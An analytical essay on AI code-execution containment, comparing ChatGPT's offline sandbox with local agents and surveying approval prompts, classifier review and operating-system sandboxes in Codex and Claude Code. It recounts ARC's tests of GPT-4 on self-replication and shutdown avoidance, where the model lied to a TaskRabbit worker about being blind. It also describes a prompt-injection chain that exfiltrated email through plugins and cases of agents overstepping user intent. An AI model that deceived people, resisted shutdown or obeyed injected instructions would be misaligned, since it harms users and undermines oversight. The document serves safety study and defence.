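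Dalrymple complained that OpenAI had blocked one route to the outside world while opening a much wider one. The reply implied that neither decision mattered much, because developers could already connect the model to whatever they liked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise argued in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023) that anyone with API access could call GPT-4 from a Python program and run it in a loop, so if such connections made GPT-4 dangerous, the danger already existed.

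### The argument for irrelevance

A restriction is binding for a harm if that harm would become more likely without the restriction. The same restriction may help prevent one harm but do little about another that people know how to cause some other way. If OpenAI had given ChatGPT's container an internet connection in 2023 and changed nothing else, the API and Open Interpreter would still have been available. The network block was binding for any harm that would have become more common in that case. The same test works for the container's other restrictions.

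The claim that local tools made the container irrelevant needs four premises:

1. The same model, or one as good, was available outside ChatGPT.
2. A program to run the model's code was free and easy to write.
3. The people whom the container restricted would switch to such a program.
4. The container had no purpose other than restricting those people.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that people had an alternative. The conclusion also depends on premises 3 and 4, for which the evidence is much weaker.

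### When GPT-4 became available elsewhere

OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to its paying customers on the same day it began the general release of Code Interpreter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023) is dated 6 July, and Search Engine Journal (2023) quotes a tweet from that day in which OpenAI promised Code Interpreter to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers over the next week.

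Some subscribers still had to wait for access to GPT-4 through the API. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI said it was limiting access at first to existing developers with a history of successful payments and planned to admit new ones by the end of July. A subscriber who had never used the API might have had Code Interpreter for a few weeks before being able to buy GPT-4 separately. The delay does not seem to have lasted much longer, since OpenAI wrote in November that GPT-4 had become available to all developers in July.

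The position in March is less clear, because OpenAI was limiting access to both plugins and the GPT-4 API. Another person replying to Dalrymple said the plugins ran only on GPT-3.5, an older model. Commenters on *GPT-4 Plugs In*, the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, disagreed about this. If the plugins used GPT-3.5, developers already had a close equivalent, because OpenAI had started selling API access to GPT-3.5 Turbo that month.

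One LessWrong commenter objected that OpenAI had trained its model to use plugins, which outside developers could not do. A developer could describe a tool in the model's input, but the description used up some of the limited space there, and the model might keep making the same mistakes with the tool. Other commenters questioned whether OpenAI had said it trained the model this way. Mowshowitz accepted that such training made the official plugins "substantially stronger than improvised alternatives", but still doubted that they changed the model's underlying capabilities much.

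The objection is stronger for an unfamiliar plugin than for Python, which GPT-4 could already write. It was also much weaker by July, when the API included function calling and outside developers could pay to use a model with some of the same training.

So premise 1 was largely true by the time most subscribers had Code Interpreter, but because OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 through its API. The models that people could run without a vendor were much weaker in 2023, so OpenAI could have made the container's limits harder to avoid by withholding GPT-4 from the API. It could also close the accounts of API customers who broke its rules, even if they ran the code on their own computers.

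OpenAI now has less influence over the local alternatives to its sandbox. According to GitPedia's *Openinterpreter* (2026), the current version of Open Interpreter is a coding agent for open models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, none of which OpenAI controls.

### How easy it was to run the code

The basic program is short. This outline leaves out the details of contacting the API and starting Python, but a programmer could write each missing function in a few lines:

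```python
history = instructions + task
while True:
    reply = ask_model(history)      # send the text to the API
    code = find_code(reply)         # look for a block of Python
    if code is None:
        break
    history += reply + run(code)    # add the output and continue
print(reply)
```

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit with early access to several versions of GPT-4, had used a program of this kind to evaluate the model before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, a document about the model's risks that accompanied the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC combined GPT-4 with "a simple read-execute-print loop", which ran the model's code and returned the results. The program also let the model reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself.

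ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could operate independently if it had these tools. It asked whether a version of the program running on a cloud server, with a small amount of money and an account with a language model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down. ARC tested some of the necessary steps, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces of activity on the current one.

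ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, but OpenAI called the experiments preliminary. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks. It also did not have the final version, which could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better.

In the best-known example, the model asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes "heavy human scaffolding" behind the episode, with a researcher prompting the model, so the model acted less independently than it might seem.

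The tests suggest that a code-running loop was easy to build, but also that it could do little to help a model that lost track of long tasks. Removing the container did not make GPT-4 a capable independent agent.

Another of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemistry papers, finding molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. The system started from a leukaemia drug and found alternative chemicals that were for sale. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package then arrived at the tester's home. At that point, the supplier's checks mattered more than any restriction on where GPT-4's code could run.

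Open Interpreter saved people the work of writing the loop. In November 2024, Willison started it with a single command, without installing it first, and pasted in an API key. That is easy for a programmer but probably much harder for someone who has never opened a terminal or bought API access.

### How many people would switch

Brady (2023) reported in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the 100 million figure on 6 November. No comparable count exists for local agents at that date. The best available clue to how many people used Open Interpreter is its number of stars on GitHub, the website where its developers published the code. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add to a project with one click.

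RepositoryStats' *OpenInterpreter / open-interpreter* lists 58,120 stars in a snapshot taken well after November 2023, when the count was probably lower. Even if every star represented a regular user, that would be about 0.06% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

That comparison makes the local tool look too small, because most ChatGPT users did not pay for it and did not have Code Interpreter. Plus subscribers are the better comparison. Latent Space estimated that there were about two million of them in July, and the same 58,120 stars would be about 3% of that number.

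But star counts don't measure how many people use a project. People can star a project they never run, and their stars remain if they stop using it. The Linux Foundation also warns on its page about Open Interpreter that factors other than "genuine community engagement" can influence star counts. By May 2026 the project had 63,600 stars but was gaining only four a week, according to Star History's *openinterpreter/open-interpreter* (2026). Most of those stars were several years old, and many were for the original program, which volunteers now maintain elsewhere.

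The smaller project gptme shows the same problem. Ecosyste.ms' *gptme* describes it as an "unconstrained local alternative to ChatGPT's Code Interpreter". It had 3,745 stars but only 1,306 downloads in the previous month. Downloads are a poor measure of use too, because an automated system can download a package many times for one developer, while someone who installed it months ago can use it daily without being counted that month. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains how to query the logs behind these counts.

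Counting only Open Interpreter and gptme users would also miss people who wrote their own programs. Nairametrics' *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users as OpenAI launches GPT-4 Turbo* (2023) reports that more than two million developers were using OpenAI's platform. That is about as many people as had Plus in July. Many of these developers could have set up a local agent in minutes, though nobody seems to know how many did. A developer could also build an application that ran code for thousands of people who didn't need to install anything.

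The numbers are therefore consistent with a wide range of possibilities, but they make it unlikely that most people with access to Code Interpreter moved to local tools in 2023.

ChatGPT users had good reasons not to switch to a local tool. Someone averaging the amounts in orders.csv would never notice the sandbox's network block, so it gave them no reason to leave. For people who did notice, switching meant paying for the API separately and using a terminal. A commenter on Open Interpreter's Product Hunt page said that people comfortable with a terminal could get the same results "even if this tool didn't exist". He recommended building a graphical interface to reach everyone else, and Killian Lucas agreed.

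The difficulty of installation weakens the argument that free local tools made the container irrelevant. The people who would have benefited most from a local agent had the most trouble installing one, while those who could switch most easily could often already run model-written code without Open Interpreter, by copying it from ChatGPT.

An official feature also carries the vendor's endorsement. One LessWrong commenter argued that people who have to assemble a risky system themselves have time to wonder why the vendor doesn't offer it, and may stop or take precautions. When the vendor does offer it, people with less technical knowledge may assume that somebody has checked its safety. Mowshowitz gave similar reasons why OpenAI's plugins could add risk even though the API was already available. Plugins made the connections easier to use and trust, rewarded developers for building more of them,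 and could encourage bad habits. These are the best answers to the question Dalrymple was asked about what plugins enabled, because much of the change was in how many people would make such connections.

The premise that people would switch to local tools has since become more plausible. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe a version of Codex that can click and type in Windows applications, while the project files and command line stay on the user's computer. ChatGPT customers can now get a local agent from OpenAI instead of looking for a free tool on GitHub.

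### Other ways out of ChatGPT

In 2023, people could get around some of the container's restrictions without leaving ChatGPT, because Zapier's plugin let the model use applications in which the user already had an account. For some harms, this was more dangerous than giving the Python container an internet connection. A connection would have let Python download public web pages, but Zapier could give the model access to the user's Gmail, which Python could not have read without a password or key.

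Before the launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, carry out prompt injections and misuse the information they received. OpenAI wrote that it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour and decide how gradually to release plugins.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger later demonstrated one such attack, which Willison (2023) called the first working example he had seen. ChatGPT used a plugin called WebPilot to open a web page containing a prompt injection. The injected text made ChatGPT fetch the user's latest emails through Zapier, then send their contents out by using WebPilot to visit another web address. The attack did not involve Code Interpreter, so even a perfect container would not have prevented it.

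Dalrymple was therefore right that the offline interpreter gave a misleading picture of what ChatGPT as a whole could do. But the network block still served a purpose, because each of the 50,000 Zapier actions was a defined operation in a particular application, such as sending an email. Users could not ordinarily scan thousands of network addresses with those actions, as they could with a short Python script. One person replying to Dalrymple expected some actions to come "pretty close to code" and saw a 40% chance that someone would find a way to run code through them within a couple of weeks.

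Plugins were also awkward to use. Willison quoted the developer Matt Rickard, who thought that people who knew what they wanted could often get it with a few clicks on the relevant website. The number of connected applications is a poor guide to how often people used them through ChatGPT.

In August 2023, E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents, offered a much closer substitute for an online Code Interpreter. Its ChatGPT plugin gave the model a Linux machine in the cloud, where it could run any terminal command, use many programming languages and connect to the internet. E2B described the plugin as the official one "on steroids". The company was looking for testers and planned to release the plugin in ChatGPT's store.

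E2B's plugin ran code without the network block, away from both the user's laptop and OpenAI's servers. People could get internet access without exposing their own files or learning to use a terminal. If many subscribers had adopted it, OpenAI's network block would have protected outsiders much less, but separating customers on OpenAI's own servers would have been just as important.

### Which protections local tools could replace

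Under the fourth premise, the container is an obstacle to what users wanted to do. That description fits some of the container's five possible protections much better than others.

The container protected OpenAI's servers and other customers no matter how many people switched to local tools. Someone trying to steal another customer's spreadsheet from those servers would need to run code there, and running Open Interpreter on a laptop would not get them around the container. Removing the isolation between containers would have made this theft much easier.

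Code run in ChatGPT's container could not reach the files on users' laptops, but people who switched to Open Interpreter gave up that protection. The network block did little to protect those files, and may even have put more of them at risk by giving some people a reason to switch.

For accidents that affect outsiders, such as a buggy script flooding a website, the block's benefit depends mostly on where people run their code, because it prevents these accidents in ChatGPT sessions but not in local ones. The benefit would shrink slightly if a few people left ChatGPT, and a mass departure would eliminate most of it.

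A model acting against its instructions cannot move itself to Open Interpreter, because it does not choose which program runs its code. Keeping most sessions offline prevents most cases of a harm that happens occasionally, such as a model publishing private data. But a single unrestricted session might be enough for some harms, such as a model copying itself to another server and continuing to operate there. Securing millions of ChatGPT sessions would only make such a harm less likely. ARC's results suggest that GPT-4 could not copy itself this way in 2023.

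The argument that the container was irrelevant is strongest for malicious users, who often did not need GPT-4 at all. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploring networks or exploiting their weaknesses, so an attacker could scan a company's network with an ordinary scanning program. A container with internet access would still have given attackers a convenient machine whose traffic appeared to come from OpenAI. Blocking that access prevented this, though attackers could rent a server elsewhere.

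### A calculation with invented figures

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who switches. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose 1,000,000 people each run 10 sessions, and one in every 10,000 unrestricted sessions causes an accident that a container would prevent. Without a container, the 10,000,000 sessions cause 1,000 accidents. If OpenAI uses a container and 1% of users switch to local tools, those 10,000 people run 100,000 unrestricted sessions and cause 10 accidents. The container prevents the other 990, or 99%.

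The people who switch might use the tools far more than average, since heavy users have more reason to mind the restrictions. If each of them runs 500 sessions, together they cause 500 accidents. Without the container, the total would be 1,490. The container still prevents 990 of them, but that is only 66%.

The general formula, when accidents are equally likely in every unrestricted session, is:

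share prevented = (1 − s) × a / ((1 − s) × a + s × b)

If 1% of people switched to local agents and everyone else ran 10 sessions each in the container, each person who switched would have to run 990 sessions before the container prevented only half of the accidents.

The accident rate could also differ between the groups. Programmers who read each script before approving it might have fewer accidents than people who run long tasks with confirmation turned off.

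| Invented case, with 1% of users switching | Accidents with no container | Accidents the container prevents | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchers run 10 sessions each | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| Switchers run 500 sessions each | 1,490 | 990 | 66% |
| Switchers run 500 sessions each, with half the accident rate | 1,240 | 990 | 80% |
| Switchers run 500 sessions each, with twice the accident rate | 1,990 | 990 | 50% |

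A container that prevents 99% of accidents might prevent no more than 10% of deliberate attacks. Suppose that 100 people want to use model-written code for an attack, and 90 of them switch to a local tool when they find that the container is offline. The container can then stop at most 10 attacks. It may stop fewer, because some of the remaining 10 people might copy the code from ChatGPT and run it by hand, and others might have failed anyway.

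The calculation leaves out any harm the restriction causes by driving people away. Suppose all 10,000 switchers left because of the network block, and one in 10,000 local sessions deletes important files on the user's computer. At 500 sessions each, they would suffer 500 such losses. A hosted container with internet access would have prevented these losses, but OpenAI would have had to weigh them against the harm to outsiders that the block prevented. Mowshowitz worried about a similar effect from overly strict content filters, which he expected to drive people towards open-source alternatives.

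The actual switching rate, accident rate and number of attackers are unknown. But for ordinary accidents, local tools would make the container irrelevant only if they accounted for most of the risky sessions, and there is no sign of that in the 2023 adoption figures.

### What this means for AI boxing

Discussions of AI boxing often assumed that developers would at least try to keep a powerful AI cut off from the world. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) has one speaker ask why programmers would not keep an AI "in sealed hardware" with a single communications channel to themselves until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky argues against this proposal through a second speaker, who replies that a box might work for an AI less intelligent than humans, but that a much smarter one would persuade someone to let it out.

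Some people did support the idea. In his later rules for role-playing the situation, Yudkowsky wrote that he would run the test only with people who were "actually advocating" a box for an AI smarter than humans. The proposal was about what developers should do, though it is easy to misread as a firm prediction of what they would do.

ChatGPT's release only partly supports the expectation that developers would box their systems. OpenAI put the code in an offline container, which made it somewhat less useful. But it left the model connected to a rapidly growing number of users, and the API let software act on the model's output. Anyone with an account could use OpenAI's channels, whereas the only channel in Yudkowsky's dialogue goes to the original programmers. Three and a half months after OpenAI called the offline container the right initial tradeoff, it was selling GPT-4 to all established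 API customers.

Customers wanted to connect the model to other systems, and OpenAI had a business reason to let them, so no AI had to talk a gatekeeper into it. The dialogue does not cover commercial pressure as a way for a box to open.

In his rules, Yudkowsky describes an internet connection that can send arbitrary GET requests as something "a real AI could obviously use to get loose". OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that limiting ChatGPT's browsing plugin to GET requests reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. Yudkowsky had a superhuman AI in mind, but Rehberger's attack shows that even a much weaker model can leak private data by visiting a web address.

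A LessWrong commenter wondered whether the safety community had contributed to this outcome. In this account, technology optimists proposed boxing, Yudkowsky convinced people that it would fail against a superhuman AI, and developers concluded that it was not worth trying. The commenter admitted that nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been slower to connect its models to the internet if researchers had campaigned for imperfect boxes. OpenAI also had a simpler reason not to box GPT-4 more tightly, since its testers had found the model ineffective at the behaviour that would make a box necessary. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do with a model it believed to be dangerous.

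The argument that local tools made the container irrelevant applies only to models the public can already reach. Open Interpreter can run code from a model only if the user can send that model a request or download a copy of it. While ARC was testing GPT-4 before its release, an outsider could not get the same model by installing a free program, so the limits on ARC's tests could restrict its use in a way that ChatGPT's network block later did not. The same applies to any model that a company keeps private.

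## Approval prompts and sandboxes on the user's own machine

A local agent runs outside ChatGPT's container, but a permission system or isolation can replace some of the container's protection. Under a permission system, a person or a second model reviews each command before it runs. Isolation relies on the operating system to block any action outside limits that the user or vendor set in advance, so commands don't need individual review.

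Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of using an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The possible damage has grown because Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Approval prompts mainly make harmful commands less likely to run, while isolation limits the damage from any that still run, including those a reviewer approved by mistake. The original Open Interpreter relied mostly on approval prompts, so much of its safety depended on how carefully people answered them.

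### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code is Anthropic's local coding agent. In its original default mode, it asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

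A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 proposed commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, noting that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. This difference gives the suspicion some support, but people can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed bug fix.

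An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One likely reason is that reading each prompt takes effort and almost never turns up a problem, so people stop reading them. Developers may also face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

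The testers worked in a special environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic review the default. People may well do better on their own computers. But even if they caught dangerous commands at three times the rate the testers did at the start of a session, they would still approve about half of them.

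### How often people switch prompts off

Many users turn off some approval prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run. Anthropic considers this essentially the same as allowing every command, because such a program can start any other program.

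Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned on a mode that bypasses the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, though some may have done so only once. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better guide to everyday risk. It excludes sessions in which a broad rule had much the same effect, but it may include some that ran inside a container, where skipping the prompts is less dangerous.

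*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with OpenAI's Codex. Codex asked for approval of mundane network calls and simple Python scripts, and frustrated users switched to full access, which removes the limits. A strict approval system can therefore protect people less than a looser one they are willing to keep. Open Interpreter's `-y` option similarly let users skip approval prompts in 2023.

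### Why a good reviewer still misses something

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful commands, which is far better than Anthropic's testers managed, and meets 20 of them over several months. The chance of catching all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance of missing at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but someone who doesn't know that `unlink` deletes a file will probably miss every command that uses it. This clustering raises the chance of catching all 20 commands above 12%, though the reviewer still misses two on average.

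A reviewer would have to catch about 99% of harmful commands to cut the chance of missing at least one from 88% to 19%. A sandbox would have the same effect if it made 18 of the 20 commands harmless, leaving the original reviewer only two to judge. The chance of missing at least one would then be 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%.

OpenAI has published a snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval, while the other 720 would have interrupted the user. That is 93% fewer interruptions than asking about every action, but the practical reduction is probably smaller, since few agents would ask before every file they read. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratio depends on the task and the settings.

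At that ratio, a session with 100 actions would produce about seven prompts, well short of the 50 by which Anthropic's testers had almost stopped catching dangerous commands. But even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Most of the sandbox's benefit comes from the actions that can run without anyone's approval.

### A second model as the reviewer

A vendor can also have another model do the reviewing, since a model doesn't get tired or bored. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions.

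Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit the current project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it processes the same information again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but removes Claude's explanations and the output of earlier commands. This prevents Claude's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps out most prompt injections, which arrive in the output. If Claude followed an instruction hidden in orders.csv to upload the whole folder, the classifier would receive the user's request for an average and a command that uploads files, but not the hidden instruction or Claude's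 explanation for following it.

The missing information can matter, however. If Claude tries to cancel a job on a shared server, the classifier cannot distinguish a job name that Claude looked up from one it made up.

Anthropic gave its testers and auto mode the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

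The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without realising that Claude would overwrite the project's shared history to do it.

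With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but that would interrupt more legitimate work. The quick first decision alone missed only 6.6% of the actions it should have blocked, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second decision cuts those false alarms to 0.4%.

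Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately tested auto mode with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. According to Anthropic, which commissioned the test, none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

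These results are weaker evidence about the reviewers than they seem. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models even in bypass mode, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to catch. Codex's automatic review keeps the sandbox on, while full access removes it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

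OpenAI's reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. OpenAI says the action does not run if the reviewer takes too long or gives an answer that Codex can't read.

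Neither company treats the second model as a replacement for all other protections. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, still recommended isolated environments because the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. In August, Anthropic continued to advise people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Codex's sandbox modes

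OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex has two separate controls. The sandbox mode sets what commands can do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. The three common modes are:

| Sandbox mode | Reading files | Changing files | Outbound network access for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Allowed | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| `workspace-write` | Allowed | Allowed in the project and temporary folders; needs approval elsewhere | Off unless the user enables it or approves a request |
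| `danger-full-access` | Whatever the user's account can read | Whatever the user's account can change | Whatever the user has |

The entries that need approval apply under the `on-request` policy. Under the `never` policy, Codex does not ask, and commands that need more access fail. A user can combine `never` with `workspace-write` to remove every prompt while keeping the sandbox. The original Open Interpreter offered no such combination by default.

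Codex recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control, where software such as Git keeps earlier versions of the files, and `read-only` for other folders. This makes sense because the sandbox does not stop Codex from ruining a file inside the project, so the user needs a way to recover it. Even in `workspace-write` mode, Codex protects the saved history by making the project's `.git` folder read-only. It does the same for a folder that holds Codex's settings.

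Codex can write only within the project folder, but its default mode can read files almost anywhere on the computer, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. A password saved in another folder could therefore end up in the output that Codex sends to the model, unless the user has blocked Codex from reading that file.

Being able to read files outside the project folder makes some useful tasks possible. Suppose Willison had asked Codex, working in another folder, to find the largest files on his desktop. The sandbox would have allowed the search but blocked a script that tried to delete those files. The original Open Interpreter would have run both once he approved them. But if he had made the desktop his project folder and chosen `workspace-write`, Codex's sandbox would have allowed the deletion too.

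### One command at the edge of the sandbox

Suppose a user starts Codex in a project folder that contains orders.csv. The user asks it to put a copy of the file on the desktop and download the latest exchange rates. Codex is in `workspace-write` mode with network access off, and the model proposes this command:

```bash
cp orders.csv ~/Desktop/orders.csv ; curl https://example.com/rates.csv -o rates.csv
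```

Codex starts a shell inside the sandbox and passes it the command. The shell runs `cp`, which can read orders.csv. But when `cp` tries to create a file on the desktop, the operating system blocks it, and `cp` prints an error.

Because of the semicolon, the shell continues anyway and starts `curl`, which tries to contact the website. The sandbox blocks the connection, and `curl` prints an error as well. Neither refusal required anyone to read the command or decide whether it was dangerous.

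Codex returns both errors to the model, which might save the copy inside the project or request to run the command outside the sandbox. Under the `on-request` policy, the user then gets an approval prompt, unless they have assigned these requests to the reviewing model. Codex can also request approval before it first tries the command.

Approving the request would ordinarily allow both halves of the command, which would be fine here. If a prompt injection had changed the second half to upload orders.csv to a stranger, the sandbox would still have blocked it, but the user would have seen a similar-looking prompt and might have approved it. The sandbox doesn't protect against actions the user has exempted from its restrictions.

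The model could also have put both steps in a Python script, `update.py`. A person approving `python update.py` might not read the script. The sandbox would apply the same limits either way, because every program that a command starts inherits them.

### How the operating system enforces the limits

OpenAI's most recent account of the design, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026), presents one set of file and network limits that users control on macOS, Linux and Windows. Bolin describes the sandbox as an extra layer on top of the model's training. Codex runs commands very often, and OpenAI wanted it to do so in the user's existing environment without unlimited access.

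On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, a sandbox system that comes with macOS. Codex gives Seatbelt a profile that matches the chosen mode, and macOS applies the profile to the command. On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp, which limits the requests the program can make to the kernel.

Sandboxing Codex was harder on Windows. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had no sandbox. They had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine from Microsoft, but Codex needed to work with the user's real files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include Windows Sandbox.

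Wiesen's first version created an extra identity for Codex's commands. A command could change a file only if both the user and this identity had permission, and the identity had permission mainly in the project folder. This worked well for files.

It did not work for the network, because ordinary users can't usually change the Windows firewall. Instead, Codex changed settings that many programs check before connecting, so that their traffic went to a dead address. A program could ignore the settings and connect directly, so Wiesen called this block "advisory" and thought it too weak to rely on. It had the same flaw as removing a network-testing command from ChatGPT's container.

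The current version creates two Windows accounts, one for commands with network access and one for those without. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account. The user must grant administrator permission during setup, but the limit no longer depends on whether a program follows it. OpenAI lists both the older and newer designs in its Windows settings, so two users with network access switched off may not be equally protected.

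A user who turns on network access can restrict it to an allowlist with a second setting. Without that setting, commands can connect to any address. OpenAI warns that the allowlist does not completely prevent DNS rebinding, an attack in which an approved domain name starts pointing to a different computer, such as one on the user's home network.

Codex's search tool is separate from its commands' network access. By default, it returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. This makes it harder for someone to plant a prompt injection on a page just before Codex reads it, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

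Sandboxes also differ in which parts of an agent they cover. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs and any programs they start. Claude's file-editing tools and connections to outside services run outside the sandbox. A user who turned on the sandbox and switched off all permission checks could still lose files through the editing tools.

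Anthropic also considers sandboxing hard to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. That helps explain why Anthropic put so much work into automatic review.

### What other open-source agents did

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, chosen from 22 candidates because they were specifically for programming, had readable code and differed enough in design. Rombaut traced how one fixed version of each agent worked and recorded the files and line numbers behind his findings. He used AI coding assistants to help navigate the code and checked their observations against the source.

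Five of the 13 agents ran commands in Docker containers, and only Codex used an operating-system sandbox. The other seven used neither:

| Protection for commands | Agents |
|---|---|
| Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Operating-system sandbox | Codex |
| Neither | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode, mini-swe-agent, Cline, Moatless Tools, Agentless |

Some of the seven have other safeguards. Cline records the state of the project after each step, so the user can undo changes to files. Moatless Tools can keep its edits in memory without writing them to disk. Neither method would stop a command from sending data to another computer. Agentless is the only one that never runs commands chosen by the model, so it does not need these safeguards.

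The five agents with containers all belong to a group that Rombaut describes as built mainly for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in existing software. Containers are useful to developers running thousands of test problems because each problem can start from the same clean system.

The study also covers five command-line tools for interactive use: OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Codex, Cline and Aider. Only Codex had operating-system isolation, while the other four relied on approval rules or on the user watching. These findings describe how the tools were designed, not how people used them. A careful user could run any of them inside a container, but someone who installed one of the other four and did nothing else would have depended mostly on approvals.

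Rombaut excluded Open Interpreter because it was a general-purpose tool, and Claude Code because its source code was not public. The results therefore don't show how common isolation is among local agents overall.

### Keeping the agent outside the sandbox

If an agent has no isolation of its own, a user can add it by running the whole program in a container. The original Open Interpreter's Docker instructions described this setup, but the code the agent ran could still access its API key and network connection.

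Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes a different arrangement in which the agent runs on the user's Mac as usual but sends every command to a separate Linux system on the same computer. The agent keeps its connection to the model, but its commands can reach only the folders and websites the user has allowed.

For example, a user could share the folder containing orders.csv as read-only. A command could then calculate the average without being able to change the file or open anything on the rest of the disk. The Linux system has no network access by default. If the user adds an allowlist, the sandbox can also hide API keys from the agent and its commands, much as OpenAI's hosted shell does.

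Willison published three prototypes in November 2026. One runs Linux in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor. Another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses a virtual machine tool from Microsoft. All three accept commands in the same format, so users can run any of them with Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi.

Willison prefers keeping the agent outside the sandbox because it then can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and people can check the boundary more easily. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic reviews appear to work well, but they are tied to particular products and depend on a model's judgment. A separate sandbox offers the same protection with any model. This especially helps people who run small models on their own computers, because those models make more mistakes and are easier to fool with prompt injections.

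The sandbox helps only if the agent sends its work there. In Willison's example, the user starts Pi with its built-in tools switched off, so Pi must read and edit files through the sandbox too. If those tools stayed on, they could still act directly on the Mac.

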